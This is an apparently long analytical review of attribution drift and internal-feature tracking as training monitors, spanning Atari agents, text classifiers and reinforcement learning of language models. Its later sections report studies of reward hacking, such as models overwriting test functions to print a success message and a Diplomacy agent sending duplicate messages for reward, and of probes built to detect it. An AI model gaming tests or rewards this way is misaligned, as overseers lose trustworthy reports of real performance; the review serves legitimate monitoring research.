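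Three other saliency methods, applied to five agents per algorithm, gave broadly the same results on Breakout and Space Invaders, but the absolute shares depended on the method. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, gave the bricks more weight in PPO and A2C agents than the other methods did. A fixed alarm threshold, such as 40% on the bricks, would therefore not carry over from one method to another.

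### Pong with a second ball

For their next experiment, Beylier and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed and varied the reward. They built three versions of Pong and trained A2C agents on each:

- The baseline version has one ball and the usual rewards for scoring and missing.
- The distractor version adds a second ball that never earns or costs anything.
- The dual version rewards the agent for hitting the second ball and penalises it for missing.

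In all three, attention went first to the displayed scores, then to the ball or balls, then to the opponent's paddle, and last to the agent's own paddle. The rise in attention to the agent's paddle coincided with better play. An earlier workshop paper by Beylier and colleagues, *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (2024), had reported such phases and found them consistent across versions of a game.

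By the end of training, agents in the distractor version attended mostly to the rewarded ball, and those in the dual version mostly to the second ball. The ANOSIM value for this difference was 0.97 across 50 agents per version. Agents in the distractor version still attended somewhat to the second ball, even though it had never earned them a point.

Beylier and colleagues then gave 20 agents from each version 100 trials in which they could reach either ball but not both. The agents most often played the ball that had received more attention, and distractor-trained agents still sometimes went for the worthless one. Swapping the two balls' colours in newly trained agents didn't change the pattern of attention, so the pattern didn't come from one ball being brighter.

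This comparison avoids the confound in Breakout because every agent used A2C. But in the dual version, the reward shaped both attention and behaviour, and one could have predicted the agents' preference from the reward rules alone. The distractor version is better evidence because its reward rules give no reason to play the second ball. The leftover attention to the second ball correctly indicated a habit that the designer had not intended. It doesn't show that attention caused the habit, because an agent that had never fully learned to tell the balls apart would both attend to the second ball and play it.

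When Beylier and colleagues doubled the size of the ball in Pong but left the paddles unchanged, untrained agents attended to the ball substantially more. A large share of attention at one checkpoint may therefore reflect how many pixels the object covers. The change from the untrained network is more informative, since the object's size stays the same throughout training.

### A muscle-driven arm

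The last experiments used PPO to control a simulated human arm with 26 muscles and 5 joints. The agent received images and proprioception (information about its own body, such as joint angles). In one task, it had to park a remote-controlled car using a joystick. Attention to proprioception rose while the reward depended mainly on reaching the joystick, and attention shifted to vision when the reward came to depend on parking the car.

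Large attribution changes can therefore occur when learning is going well. This agent's attention moved from one sense to another because it had finished one part of the task and was learning the next. A monitor that raised an alarm at every large change would have given a false alarm here.

In the other task, the agent had to press whichever of four buttons matched the colour on a display. It relied more on proprioception than on vision. Beylier and colleagues suspected that it had memorised where the buttons were, so they trained ten new agents with buttons that shifted randomly by 10 cm and compared them with ten trained on fixed buttons. After 50 million steps, the agents with moving buttons attended more to the buttons (p = 0.009, Cohen's d = −1.31, where the minus sign reflects only the order of subtraction). The group averages differed by 1.31 standard deviations, which is a large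 effect.

They describe the test as a paired t-test, which would require matching each agent in one group with an agent in the other. The reported figures fit an unpaired t-test, which suits agents trained separately. With ten agents in each group, a d of 1.31 gives t = 1.31 × √5 ≈ 2.93 and a p of about 0.009. The test therefore seems to be mislabeled, but the result seems sound. With gradient saliency instead of LRP, the difference was in the same direction but was not conclusive.

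The experiment shows that the training environment changes what agents attend to, but it is weaker evidence that the original agents had overfitted. Agents with moving buttons scored −4.5 on average, against 76.4 for those with fixed buttons, so the comparison is between agents that were still struggling and agents that had mastered their task. A more direct test would have been to move the buttons for agents trained with fixed ones, equivalent to recolouring the bricks in Breakout. If those agents then pressed the places where the buttons used to be, this would confirm the suspicion that they had memorised the positions.

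### The content of attention and its stability

The successful predictions in these experiments were all based on which objects had large shares of attention. Agents that attended to the bricks failed when the bricks changed, and agents that attended to the worthless ball played it. Beylier and colleagues tracked attention profiles over training, but they did not test whether the profiles' stability, measured as drift between checkpoints, predicts later returns or failures. They mention predicting robustness as a possible future use. None of their tasks had a safety constraint, so there were no violations to predict.

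The content and stability of an agent's attributions can support opposite conclusions, as they did for the warehouse cart that ignored its speed. A QR-DQN agent whose brick share and score had both levelled off would not trigger an alarm in a stability-based monitor, yet it would still fail when the bricks changed colour. An engineer would learn more from examining which features the agent had come to rely on than from knowing that its attributions were stable.

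*Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) measures how the sensitivity of finished policies varies during a game. Korkmaz recorded the states each policy visited and, at each one, measured the size of a gradient that shows how easily a small change in the input could turn the policy away from its preferred action. In RoadRunner and Freeway, this sensitivity varied much more from state to state in policies trained to resist adversarial perturbations, which are tiny input changes designed to mislead a network, than in ordinary ones. The abstract calls this "dramatically larger oscillations over time", where time means the course of a game, not of training. The comparison involves no earlier checkpoints, so it has no direct bearing on attribution drift. It does suggest caution when measuring drift in such agents, because if sensitivity jumps between states, a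 few inputs could dominate an average over a small probe set.

With little extra work, the Breakout experiment could be used to test stability. Beylier and colleagues already measured attention repeatedly during training, and robustness every million steps, for ten agents per algorithm. An agent's drift would be the distance between its successive attention profiles. One could then check whether, among the ten DQN agents, those with the highest drift at 3 million steps had lower or less steady scores at 5 million. Comparing agents trained with the same algorithm would remove the main confound of the original comparison. However, ten agents would be too few to estimate a false alarm rate with any precision, and the test would need some runs that go badly, which may be rare for well-tuned Breakout agents.

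## Attribution drift in fine-tuned text classifiers

Beylier and colleagues followed attributions through training but did not ask when they settle. Dhayalkar's January 2026 paper addresses this question by reducing the drift curve to one number, the Reasoning Stabilization Point, which is the epoch (pass through the training data) from which attributions count as stable. The definition is precise enough to check by hand. Dhayalkar studied text classifiers trained with supervised learning, so his results apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy.

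### The stabilization rule

Dhayalkar fine-tuned two small pretrained language models, DistilBERT and MiniLM, for five epochs on each of two tasks. In SST-2 the model labels a sentence from a film review as positive or negative, and in QNLI it decides whether a sentence answers a question. He ran each combination of model and task with three random seeds. After every epoch he computed gradient-times-input attributions for the correct label on the same 500 validation examples, and used Spearman correlation to compute the drift D_t from them.

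Five epochs give four drift values, D₂ to D₅. The threshold τ is their median, and the stabilization point is the first epoch at which drift, averaged over a window of w epochs, is no higher than the threshold:

$$\tau = \text{median}(D_2, \dots, D_T), \qquad \text{RSP} = \text{smallest } t \text{ with } \frac{D_t + D_{t+1} + \dots + D_{t+w-1}}{w} \le \tau$$

Here T is the number of epochs, and Dhayalkar used a window of w = 2. He took the threshold from the run itself to avoid tuning it on out-of-distribution data (inputs unlike those in training).

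The stabilization point was epoch 3 in all 12 runs and in 12 further runs with a planted shortcut. On the original tasks, accuracy at epoch 3 was 0.2 to 1.0 percentage points below its peak. Dhayalkar concludes that attributions become stable early and that further training adds little accuracy.

### Why every run gave epoch 3

A short calculation, which is not in Dhayalkar's paper, shows that the rule gives epoch 3 for any drift curve that falls steadily. The twenty-four identical results are therefore weaker evidence of a regularity in how these models learn than they seem.

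Suppose the four drift values are 0.60, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15. The threshold is their median, which is the average of the middle two values, (0.30 + 0.20)/2 = 0.25. The window starting at epoch 2 averages 0.45, which is too high. The window starting at epoch 3 contains the two values that set the threshold, so it averages 0.25 and passes. On a falling curve, D₃ and D₄ are always the middle two values, so the window starting at epoch 3 is always the first to pass.

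| Drift curve | D₂ | D₃ | D₄ | D₅ | Threshold | Stabilization point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls throughout | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | Epoch 3 |
| Stays high, barely falls | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.885 | Epoch 3 |
| Falls, then doubles | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.25 | Epoch 3 |
| Rises throughout | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.25 | Epoch 2 |

The rule assigns the rising curve the earliest possible stabilization point, so it marks attributions as stable just as they start to change faster. Any four values pass the test, because the largest falls in either the first two epochs or the last two, and the average of the other pair can never exceed the median. Even a run with wildly unstable attributions would therefore get a stabilization point.

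The date also depends on how long training lasts. If drift kept falling, the point would be the middle of the run, so training for 11 epochs would move it to epoch 6 and training for 21 would move it to epoch 11. A window of three epochs, which Dhayalkar also allows, gives the same dates.

His wording describes a slightly different rule, in which drift "remains below a threshold" for the whole window. On the first curve in the table, that rule gives epoch 4, because D₃ is 0.30 and only the last two values are below 0.25. The reported results fit the formula rather than the wording.

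The rule also can't give lead time for monitoring, because the median requires drift values from the whole run. An engineer at epoch 3 can't yet know that it is the stabilization point. Dhayalkar suggests that stopping near this point could preserve or improve robustness to unfamiliar inputs, but that would require a threshold set in advance, and his experiments don't test the idea on unfamiliar inputs. The paper still contains a drafting note beside the suggestion about possibly removing it.

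The drift curves are better evidence of settling than the date is. Dhayalkar's plots show drift falling early and then staying low, which supports the claim that attributions settle in these classifiers, although smaller weight updates late in training could produce the same curve. The date would have been informative if the threshold had come from earlier runs, because a new run could then fail to reach that threshold.

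### A planted shortcut

In his second experiment, Dhayalkar put an artificial token at the front of 80% of the training examples, with a different token for each label, and left the validation examples unchanged. A model could then do well on most of the training data by using the token and ignoring the text.

To measure reliance on the shortcut, he took 200 training examples that contained a planted token and computed the average share of attribution that fell on it:

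$$M_t = \frac{1}{|P_s|}\sum_{x \in P_s} E_t(x)_{\text{token}}$$

where P_s is the set of 200 examples and E_t(x) holds the scaled attributions, as in the drift formula. In the representative seed that he plots for each setting, this share peaked near the stabilization point. A model can therefore enter its "stable" phase just when it relies most on the wrong feature. The warehouse cart with a constant zero weight on speed was a hypothetical example of this problem, and these are trained models.

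The timing means little, because epoch 3 is the middle of any five-epoch run. Dhayalkar's claim that drift reveals the shortcut is also too strong. He computed drift on validation examples, none of which contained a planted token, so the drift curve could reflect the shortcut only through side effects on ordinary words. The attribution share exposed the shortcut, but computing it required knowing which token to look for, and an engineer looking for an unknown shortcut would not have this information.

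Dhayalkar describes validation accuracy as still competitive, though the shortcut did have a cost:

| Model and task | Original data, epoch 3 | Original data, best | Shortcut data, epoch 3 | Shortcut data, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT, SST-2 | 90.2% | 91.2% | 88.0% | 89.9% |
| DistilBERT, QNLI | 88.1% | 88.9% | 83.5% | 84.6% |
| MiniLM, SST-2 | 91.4% | 92.1% | 89.7% | 90.6% |
| MiniLM, QNLI | 91.2% | 91.4% | 88.6% | 88.8% |

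The best accuracy fell by 1.3 to 4.4 points. These drops are easy to see next to the original results, but an engineer who saw only the last two columns would have no reason to suspect a shortcut.

Dhayalkar's attribution method, gradient-times-input, may also be unreliable. In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) planted similar tokens in the training data of text classifiers and tested which methods could find them. For BERT, the larger model from which DistilBERT derives, gradient-times-input ranked the planted token first in only 29% of SST-2 examples, while the size of the gradient alone ranked it first in 99%. For an LSTM, an older type of network, gradient-times-input found the token every time. Bastings and colleagues ranked signed scores, whereas Dhayalkar used absolute values, which would also catch a planted token with a large negative score.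 His version may therefore work better than the 29% suggests, but he does not report a comparison with other methods.

Bastings and colleagues also verified that their models used the shortcut by testing them on a set in which the planted tokens determined every label. Models trained with the shortcut scored at least 99.7%, while models trained on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. Dhayalkar could have run this check at each epoch to see whether reliance on the token rose and fell with its attribution share.

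He used small models, short training runs and modest datasets, and he cautions that longer training could have several stable phases, which a single date would not capture. He adds that a different attribution method or similarity measure could change the drift curve, and that natural shortcuts may be subtler than a planted token. He recommends using drift alongside other measures, not as a standalone test of robustness or correctness.

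### Stable attributions in worse models

Attributions can settle after a model has passed its best performance. Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, trained a network to forecast electricity demand, using ten random seeds. They averaged the attributions at each checkpoint and computed the cosine similarity between successive averages. It stayed between 0.80 and 0.98 at most checkpoints, and the ten runs varied less after epoch 50 than between epochs 10 and 40. But validation loss was lowest at epoch 5, 10 or 15 in every run. Choosing a checkpoint from the late, settled period would have meant choosing a worse forecaster. (The exact figures call for some caution, since the paper also lists a negative drift value, which is impossible for a distance.)

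Continual learning provides a comparison between methods. Here a model learns a series of tasks one after another, with little or no access to the earlier data. This is closer to reinforcement learning than ordinary fine-tuning is, because the training data change along the way. In 2024, Cai, Ling and colleagues, in *Is Our Continual Learner Reliable?*, compared nine continual-learning methods by how far the SHAP values for an image changed as the model learned later tasks. Their score for one image is

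$$\text{SHAPC}(x) = \frac{\sum_{i \in A \cap B} e^{-|s_i - s'_i|}}{\sum_{i \in A \cup B} e^{-|s_i - s'_i|}}$$

where s_i and s′_i are the SHAP values of pixel i before and after the later training, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. A and B are the sets of pixels with the top 30% of SHAP values at each time. The score is 1 if nothing changes and 0 if the two sets do not overlap.

Unrelated attributions would still score above 0, however. Two random sets, each containing 30% of the pixels, would share 9% of all pixels and together cover 51%, which gives a score of about 0.18 if all pixels have equal weight. Cai and colleagues do not calculate this baseline, but it helps in interpreting their results. On Split CIFAR-10, the model learns ten image classes two at a time. With three methods, it forgot most of what it had learned. Accuracy for these methods was about 20%, and consistency was between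 0.23 and 0.27, not far above the random baseline.

The other six methods had accuracies of 63% to 77% and consistencies of 0.31 to 0.45. Severe forgetting was therefore associated with unstable attributions, but among these six, the two most consistent methods were the two least accurate. iCaRL had the highest consistency, 0.45, and an accuracy of 63%, while BFP had the highest accuracy, 77%, and a consistency of 0.32. Cai and colleagues suggest that iCaRL keeps its representation of old images steady but learns new classes less well. If so, part of its stability comes from learning less. They still recommend choosing the more consistent of two methods with similar accuracy, but they don't test whether it is better in other respects, such as robustness.

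Some continual-learning methods, such as RRR, enforce attribution stability directly. RRR stores a saliency map with each saved image and penalises later departures from it. Elisha, Barkan and Koenigstein (2026), in *Semantic Concept Steering Breaks the Explanation Drift Loop in Continual Learning*, object that the stored map comes from the model itself. If the model already relied on the background when the map was saved, the penalty reinforces that reliance.

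Their alternative, C³L, rewards attention to image regions that show defining parts of an object, such as a curved beak. A language model names the parts and a separate segmentation model locates them. On a set of skin images in which skin tone is a misleading cue, C³L reached 60% accuracy and RRR reached 39%. This is consistent with the objection, but C³L also has information about the relevant regions that RRR lacks, which could also explain the gap. A direct test would compare RRR models whose stored maps were right with RRR models whose stored maps were wrong.

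### What changes in reinforcement learning

Even when one of Dhayalkar's classifiers relied on the planted token, the 20% of training examples without one continued to train it to use the rest of the text. A reinforcement learning agent may lose such corrective evidence because its policy determines which inputs it encounters. Suppose the warehouse cart wrongly learns that driving on with a low battery is dangerous, so it always brakes when its charge is low. Unless it explores, it never learns that driving on is safe. It keeps relying on charge, and its attributions may look stable because the policy no longer produces evidence against that reliance.

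In reinforcement learning, each update on a small batch of experiences also shifts the network's outputs for states outside the batch, as *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes. A single update changes the agent's preferred action in about 10% of all states in a typical DQN run on Atari games, according to *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022).

These are changes in actions, and attributions may not change with them. When two Q-values are almost equal, a tiny update can reverse their order while barely altering the attributions for either. Such reversals do complicate the choice of what to explain. Dhayalkar always explained the score for the correct label, and that label never changed. An agent has no correct label, and if an engineer explains whichever action the agent currently prefers, measured drift will jump every time that preference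 flips. Attributing the Q-value of a fixed action, or the difference between the Q-values of two fixed actions, would avoid those jumps.

In Q-learning, the target of learning also changes, because it includes the agent's own estimate of future rewards. When the agent discovers a better route, the value of every state leading to it should rise. Low drift then could mean the agent is failing to learn from the discovery.

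A monitor would also need a different stabilization rule. Reinforcement learning has no natural epochs, and longer gaps between checkpoints allow more change, so engineers would have to fix the number of steps between them. They would also have to set the threshold using earlier runs, including some that failed. Under Dhayalkar's rule, a run that settled and then became unstable could keep its early stabilization point, as the third curve in the table does, even though the monitor should catch the late rise.

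The planted-shortcut experiment would transfer more easily. An engineer could add a lamp to the cart's state that lights up when braking is the right action in 80% of training episodes, and is random in the rest. The engineer could then measure the cart's reliance on the lamp directly by reversing the lamp at each checkpoint and counting how often the cart's action changes. The probe set would have to include states with the lamp on and states with it off to give drift a fair chance of detecting the shortcut.

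## Internal features tracked during reinforcement learning of language models

Dhayalkar's classifiers were small language models trained on labelled examples. Developers also train large language models with reinforcement learning, for instance by rewarding them for winning a game or writing code that passes tests. Researchers who follow these models through training rarely compute attributions. They usually track internal features, which are patterns in a network's activations and provide different information from attributions.

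### Representation and dependence

At each layer, a language model computes a list of numbers, its activations, for every token (a word or part of a word) in the text. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few patterns from a large learned dictionary:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

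Here x is the list of activations and x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it. The list z has one entry per pattern, and almost all entries are zero. Each entry is an internal feature, and researchers work out its meaning by reading the texts on which it is most active.

A concept direction is simpler. A researcher writes N pairs of sentences that differ in one concept, such as taking a shortcut, and averages the difference between their activations:

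$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h_i^{+} - h_i^{-}\right)$$

The concept score of a new text with activations h is the projection h · d.

Both methods record what a network represents, whereas an attribution measures how much the network's output depends on an input. Suppose a neural network for the warehouse cart computes the cart's speed in a middle layer, but later layers don't use it. The speed feature is active whenever the cart moves, but the attribution for speed is zero. If training then gave speed a positive weight in the later layers, the cart would become dangerous, and the attribution would reveal the change while the feature stayed the same.

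Multiplying features by the weights that act on them closes part of this gap. *IR$^3$* (2026) does this for a model that scores texts, and the products break the score down by feature. This resembles gradient-times-input, with internal features in place of inputs. The training studies described below track only activations, though some also alter the features to see whether behaviour changes.

### Two Diplomacy runs

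*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two runs that trained Qwen3-235B-A22B, a 235-billion-parameter model, to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and fight over territory. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model play a group of games from the same starting conditions, then makes the choices from games that scored above the group's average more likely. Each run had 25 training steps of 128 games each. The model improved in one run and levelled off in the other.

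Yan and colleagues fed transcripts from the agent they were training to a different model, Gemma 3 27B, and recorded features from a ready-made autoencoder with about 262,000 features. These features therefore describe how Gemma represents the agent's text, not the agent's own internals. They can be used to tag the agent's behaviour, but they don't directly measure what its decisions depended on.

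At each training step, Yan and colleagues fitted a linear probe, a logistic regression on 20 selected features, to tell which of the two runs a game came from. They measured the probe's area under the curve (AUC) on games not used for fitting. The AUC is the probability that the probe ranks a random game from the successful run above a random game from the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It rose to at least 0.8 from step 6 onward and was nearly perfect after step 9. The two runs' rewards did not separate until step 9, three steps after the AUC reached 0.8.

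The signal came mainly from a single feature, which marked correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game, a skill only the successful agent learned. The feature changed sharply from step 6 in the successful run and stayed roughly constant in the failing run, so a monitor that treated change as a warning would have flagged the successful run. *Localizing RL-Induced Tool Use to a Single Crosscoder Feature* (2026) also reports a change concentrated in a single feature, in another model.

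An engineer also could not have used the three steps as advance warning. The probe needed games from both runs, labelled by run, and could show only that the runs differed. Any lasting difference would have been enough to separate them, such as one agent starting to write its messages in French. An engineer with only the failing run would have seen one flat feature among 262,000, with no reason to expect it to rise.

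A result from Chen, Le and colleagues (2026), in *SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry*, shows how little two runs can establish. Suppose n₁ runs of one kind and n₂ of another do not really differ. The probability that their measurements still fall into two separate ranges is at most

$$\frac{2\,n_1!\,n_2!}{(n_1+n_2)!}$$

Chen and colleagues prove this for a model's distance from its starting point, but the same counting argument applies to any measurement that gives one number per run. With one successful and one failed run, the bound is 1, so separation is no evidence. With four of each, the bound is about 0.03.

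Searching through many features makes the problem worse. With ten successful and ten failed runs, the bound is 1 in 92,378, so among 262,000 features unrelated to success, about three could still separate all twenty runs by chance. Unlike a random feature, the tool feature has a plausible connection to performance. But Yan and colleagues found it after they knew which run had failed, so the next step is to choose the feature and a threshold in advance and test them on new runs. A gradient-based predictor of collapse failed that kind of test, and its authors withdrew it.

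The probe also needs to be compared with a simpler baseline. Ending a phase requires an explicit tool call, so a count of successful calls might also have diverged at step 6. Yan and colleagues do not report this comparison, though they used keyword matching to check two other features.

Those two features revealed an exploit in the "good" run, where "good" means only that the reward rose. The reward included 0.02 points per message during movement phases, and the agent learned to send duplicate messages. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing.

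### Features that did not help people

Yan and colleagues found that single features were often too narrow to be informative, so they had a language model group features with similar descriptions. Each group became a hypothesis, such as "the agent increasingly adopts an imperial persona". They compared these hypotheses with single features and with hypotheses that a language model wrote from game summaries.

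In the automated test, three language models were each given two 250-token excerpts, one from the first five training steps and one from the last five, and chose the later one. They did this with and without a hypothesis as a hint, and the hypothesis counted as significant if it raised accuracy with p < 0.05. In the first of two human studies, three developers of the Diplomacy environment rated how helpful the hypotheses seemed. In the second, 32 volunteers did the same task as the language models.

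| Source of hypothesis | Significant in automated test | Rated helpful by developers | Raised volunteers' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 85% | 7 of 12 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 63% | – |
| Summaries | 3 of 14 (21%) | 90% | 1 of 6 |

The 90% figure is less impressive than it looks because the test mainly checks whether the description fits the feature. For a behaviour that supposedly increases, Yan and colleagues picked a late excerpt in which the feature was active and a random early one. A judge who knew the hypothesis could choose the excerpt with the imperial persona and be right, even if the persona was no more common late in training. Yan and colleagues found similar average gains when they drew both excerpts at random, but they give no separate figure for grouped features in that check.

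Ten of the 18 hints made volunteers less accurate. Volunteers given the hint that tool errors decrease, which is close in subject to the feature behind the early signal, were right 25% of the time, compared with 48% without a hint. Yan and colleagues point out that a short excerpt often doesn't show the behaviour the hint describes. The individual results are also noisy, because the study collected only 277 answers, or about eight per hypothesis with the hint and eight without. Developers rated the summary-based hypotheses the most helpful, but these did worst with volunteers, so experts' ratings of a feature are a poor guide to its usefulness.

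Yan and colleagues also put ten hypotheses into the prompt of an untrained model, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. They report t = 2.91 and p = 0.006, but that t-value is consistent with twenty games per condition, and they describe only ten. With ten, t would be about 2.06 and p just above 0.05. Even a clear result would show only that the instructions helped as a set, because they did not test the behaviours separately.

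### A shortcut direction with and without an exploit

Reward hacking means earning reward through a flaw in how it is computed, without doing the intended task. Wu and Tang (2026) made this behavior easy to observe in *From Rebound to Remedy* by letting two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, overwrite the function that tested their code. A program earned 0.5 points for compiling and 3 more for passing every test.

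The models tried to cheat from the start, but at first they wrote tests that their own programs failed. From about step 10 to step 25 they mostly attempted honest solutions, with little success. After that, they replaced the tests with a line that printed a success message. The pattern appeared with all five random seeds for both models.

Wu and Tang built a shortcut direction from 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming and used it to score every rollout (one complete attempt at a problem) throughout training. The average score rose with the hacking rate when the model had access to the tests and stayed flat when it did not. The score separated hacking from non-hacking rollouts with an AUC of 0.97, while directions for verbosity, formality and code style reached 0.51 to 0.57. Directions for deception and for awareness of being evaluated followed hacking less closely than the shortcut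 direction did.

This is much better evidence than the Diplomacy comparison because the runs without access show that the score does not rise in every run. But the score rose as hacking rose, and Wu and Tang report no lead time. The score therefore detects hacking in progress, and the claim that it gives early warning remains untested.

They also extracted the directions again from the original model, a model trained without access and a model trained with access. The cosine similarity with the original directions was at least 0.99 in every case, so a direction found before training can still be used for measurement afterwards. This stability would have been useless as a safety signal, however, because Phi-4-mini trained with access hacked 99.9% of test problems and its directions were as stable as those of the model trained without access.

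Wu and Tang then used the score to change the reward during training. For a rollout whose score lies z standard deviations above its group's average, the more effective version replaces the reward r with

$$r' = r\left(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z)\right)$$

where σ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0.5 at z = 0 towards 1. Rollouts at or below the average keep their reward. A simpler version subtracts αz instead. Wu and Tang compared both with a penalty from a language-model judge, and with removing the direction from the activations while the model generated its answers.

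| Method | Phi-4-mini: hacked | Phi-4-mini: solved | Llama-3.2-3B: hacked | Llama-3.2-3B: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 99.9% | 1.2% | 78.9% | 1.9% |
| Removing the direction | 72.3% | 6.1% | 53.4% | 3.0% |
| Language-model judge | 31.6% | 8.1% | 23.6% | 4.3% |
| Subtracting from the reward | 64.8% | 4.2% | 47.8% | 3.0% |
| Multiplying the reward | 24.9% | 12.0% | 15.1% | 5.1% |

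For comparison, models trained without access solved 15.2% and 6.8% of the problems.

With Wu and Tang's setting of α = 2, the multiplicative penalty, which they call a discount, can turn a positive reward negative. A hack with a reward of 3.5 and z = 1 ends up with 3.5 × (1 − 2 × 0.73) ≈ −1.6, whereas with α = 1 it would keep about 0.9. This probably explains why the hacking rate for Phi-4-mini dropped from 84.0% at α = 1 to 24.9% at α = 2. The formula also wipes out the reward of any honest rollout that scores slightly above average, so it is surprising that the penalty did almost no harm when models had no access to the tests.

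Wu and Tang write that the score used for the penalty comes from activations at the last token of the prompt. But all rollouts in a GRPO group share a prompt, so they would all have the same score and none would be penalized. The score presumably came from the generated text.

The penalty's success shows that the score identifies hacks well enough to train against, but not that the direction causes hacking, because the judge had a similar effect without using any activations. Removing the direction, which is closer to a causal test, left most of the hacking in place. Hacking may depend only partly on the direction, or the models may have learned to hack without it.

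### Carrying a threshold from one algorithm to another

Any monitor needs features that mean the same thing at every checkpoint. If researchers train a new autoencoder for each one, feature 500 at one checkpoint has no connection to feature 500 at the next. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, avoided this by training one autoencoder on activations pooled from the original model and all its checkpoints. They then measured the drift of each feature f:

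$$\Delta_f = \bar{a}_f(T) - \bar{a}_f(0)$$

Here ā_f(t) is the feature's average activation over a set of prompts at checkpoint t, and T is the last checkpoint. This measures drift in what the model represents, which can differ from attribution drift in the same way that the cart's speed feature can differ from its speed attribution.

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems for 600 steps. Only about ten features changed substantially. Those that grew stronger mostly marked formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the borders of formulas. About 86% of the total increase came in the first 50 steps.

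Du and colleagues compared the drift of all features across GRPO, a stronger GRPO configuration and two other algorithms, REINFORCE and RLOO. The Spearman correlation between two algorithms averaged 0.42. Every pair correlated positively, so training had something in common across algorithms, but a feature's rank under one was only a rough guide to its rank under another. The drift values themselves varied widely:

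| What the feature marks | GRPO, hard problems | GRPO, mixed problems | REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic operators | +0.47 | +0.81 | +0.16 |
| New reasoning steps | +0.28 | +0.63 | +0.11 |
| Problem entities and units | −0.29 | −0.38 | −0.55 |

An alarm set at a drift of 0.3 for the arithmetic feature would go off in both GRPO runs but not under REINFORCE. For the feature that marks entities and units, an alarm at −0.5 would go off only under REINFORCE. Even a perfect rank correlation would not make a threshold transfer between algorithms, because ranks don't reflect the size of the drift. The two GRPO columns also differ considerably, so a threshold would need recalibrating for new training problems as well as for a new algorithm.

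Some of the disagreement may be ordinary variation between runs. Chen and colleagues measured how far training moved the pattern of features that are active together in Qwen3-1.7B. After light GRPO training, models were 0.034 to 0.039 from the original, while separate GRPO runs were 0.035 to 0.039 apart. The models had learned their task, but the internal change was no larger than the difference between runs. Supervised fine-tuning produced a clear change of 0.057 to 0.061, with runs at most 0.038 apart. An engineer would need several runs of the same training setup to know how much drift is normal. Chen and colleagues caution that their measure isn't a causal attribution and can change when the causal connection between features does not.

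The pooled autoencoder is also limited as a monitor because it needs checkpoints from the whole run, so it can't be used while training is under way. An autoencoder trained on a single checkpoint can fail when the model changes a lot. In *Learning to Read Out* (2026), which covers pretraining, one fitted to the final checkpoint did not work on early ones. But Chen and colleagues fitted theirs to the original model, so it could be used during training, and it reconstructed the activations equally well after light GRPO training.

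Du and colleagues tested the features' effects by altering them directly, which Yan and colleagues did not do. Adding the strengthened features to the original model's activations raised its use of the required answer format from 9% to 60%, close to the trained model's 53%. Removing a different set of features they had linked to arithmetic lowered the trained model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 36% to 24%. Removing formatting features changed accuracy by less than 1 percentage point.

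The arithmetic features stayed stable during a run in which the model learned to hack its reward. During heavy training on one set of problems, the model learned to output only the answer, so its responses shrank from 205 tokens to 9 while its reward stayed high. It still wrote normal solutions to other problems, which Du and colleagues reasonably take as evidence that it had not lost its general ability. But an engineer who relied on the stability of those features would have missed the reward hacking.

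### Signals that came before sustained hacking

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, provide the most direct evidence that internal signals can give early warning of hacking. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B on programming problems with incomplete tests that the model could exploit. At each checkpoint they showed it the same problems and solutions and measured three concept directions, which represented judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the tests will accept it, and identifying a way to exploit the tests. The signals appeared at about steps 22, 43 and 96. Sustained hacking, defined as a rate of at least 25% at two consecutive evaluations, began at about step 164.

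The gaps of 68 to 142 steps are long, but Beigi and colleagues built the directions from the checkpoint at step 200, after the hacking had started, so nobody could have computed the signals at the time. Directions from an earlier run might work on a new one, but Beigi and colleagues report neither a test of this nor a false alarm rate. The false alarm rate matters especially for the first signal, because a model that learns to program honestly should also get better at judging correctness.

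Beigi and colleagues also used a second measure, based on the model's answers to direct questions about the same solutions. They compared checkpoints with similar hacking rates, which addresses the problem of a shared trend, and found that those with higher scores hacked more 20 steps later. Models that hacked less than 5% of the time but had a high score went on to hack 37% of the time on average. A single threshold still wouldn't work for all models. Llama 3 8B Instruct ended with a score of 0.82 and hacked 48% of the time, while the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model had a slightly lower score of 0.78 and hacked 65% of the time.

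Removing all three directions from the activations lowered the hacking rate by 26 percentage points, with little loss of coding accuracy on tasks without the flawed tests. But it also increased ordinary failures, so Beigi and colleagues treat the result as evidence that the directions play a causal role, not as a remedy.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) sets the threshold of an activation probe in advance, so that it flags 5% of harmless responses in separate validation data. Because this rate applies to individual responses rather than whole runs, a healthy run with 256 responses per step, as in Wu and Tang's experiments, would produce about 13 false flags per step. An engineer would therefore need another rule for deciding when to stop training. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict reward hacking before training begins.

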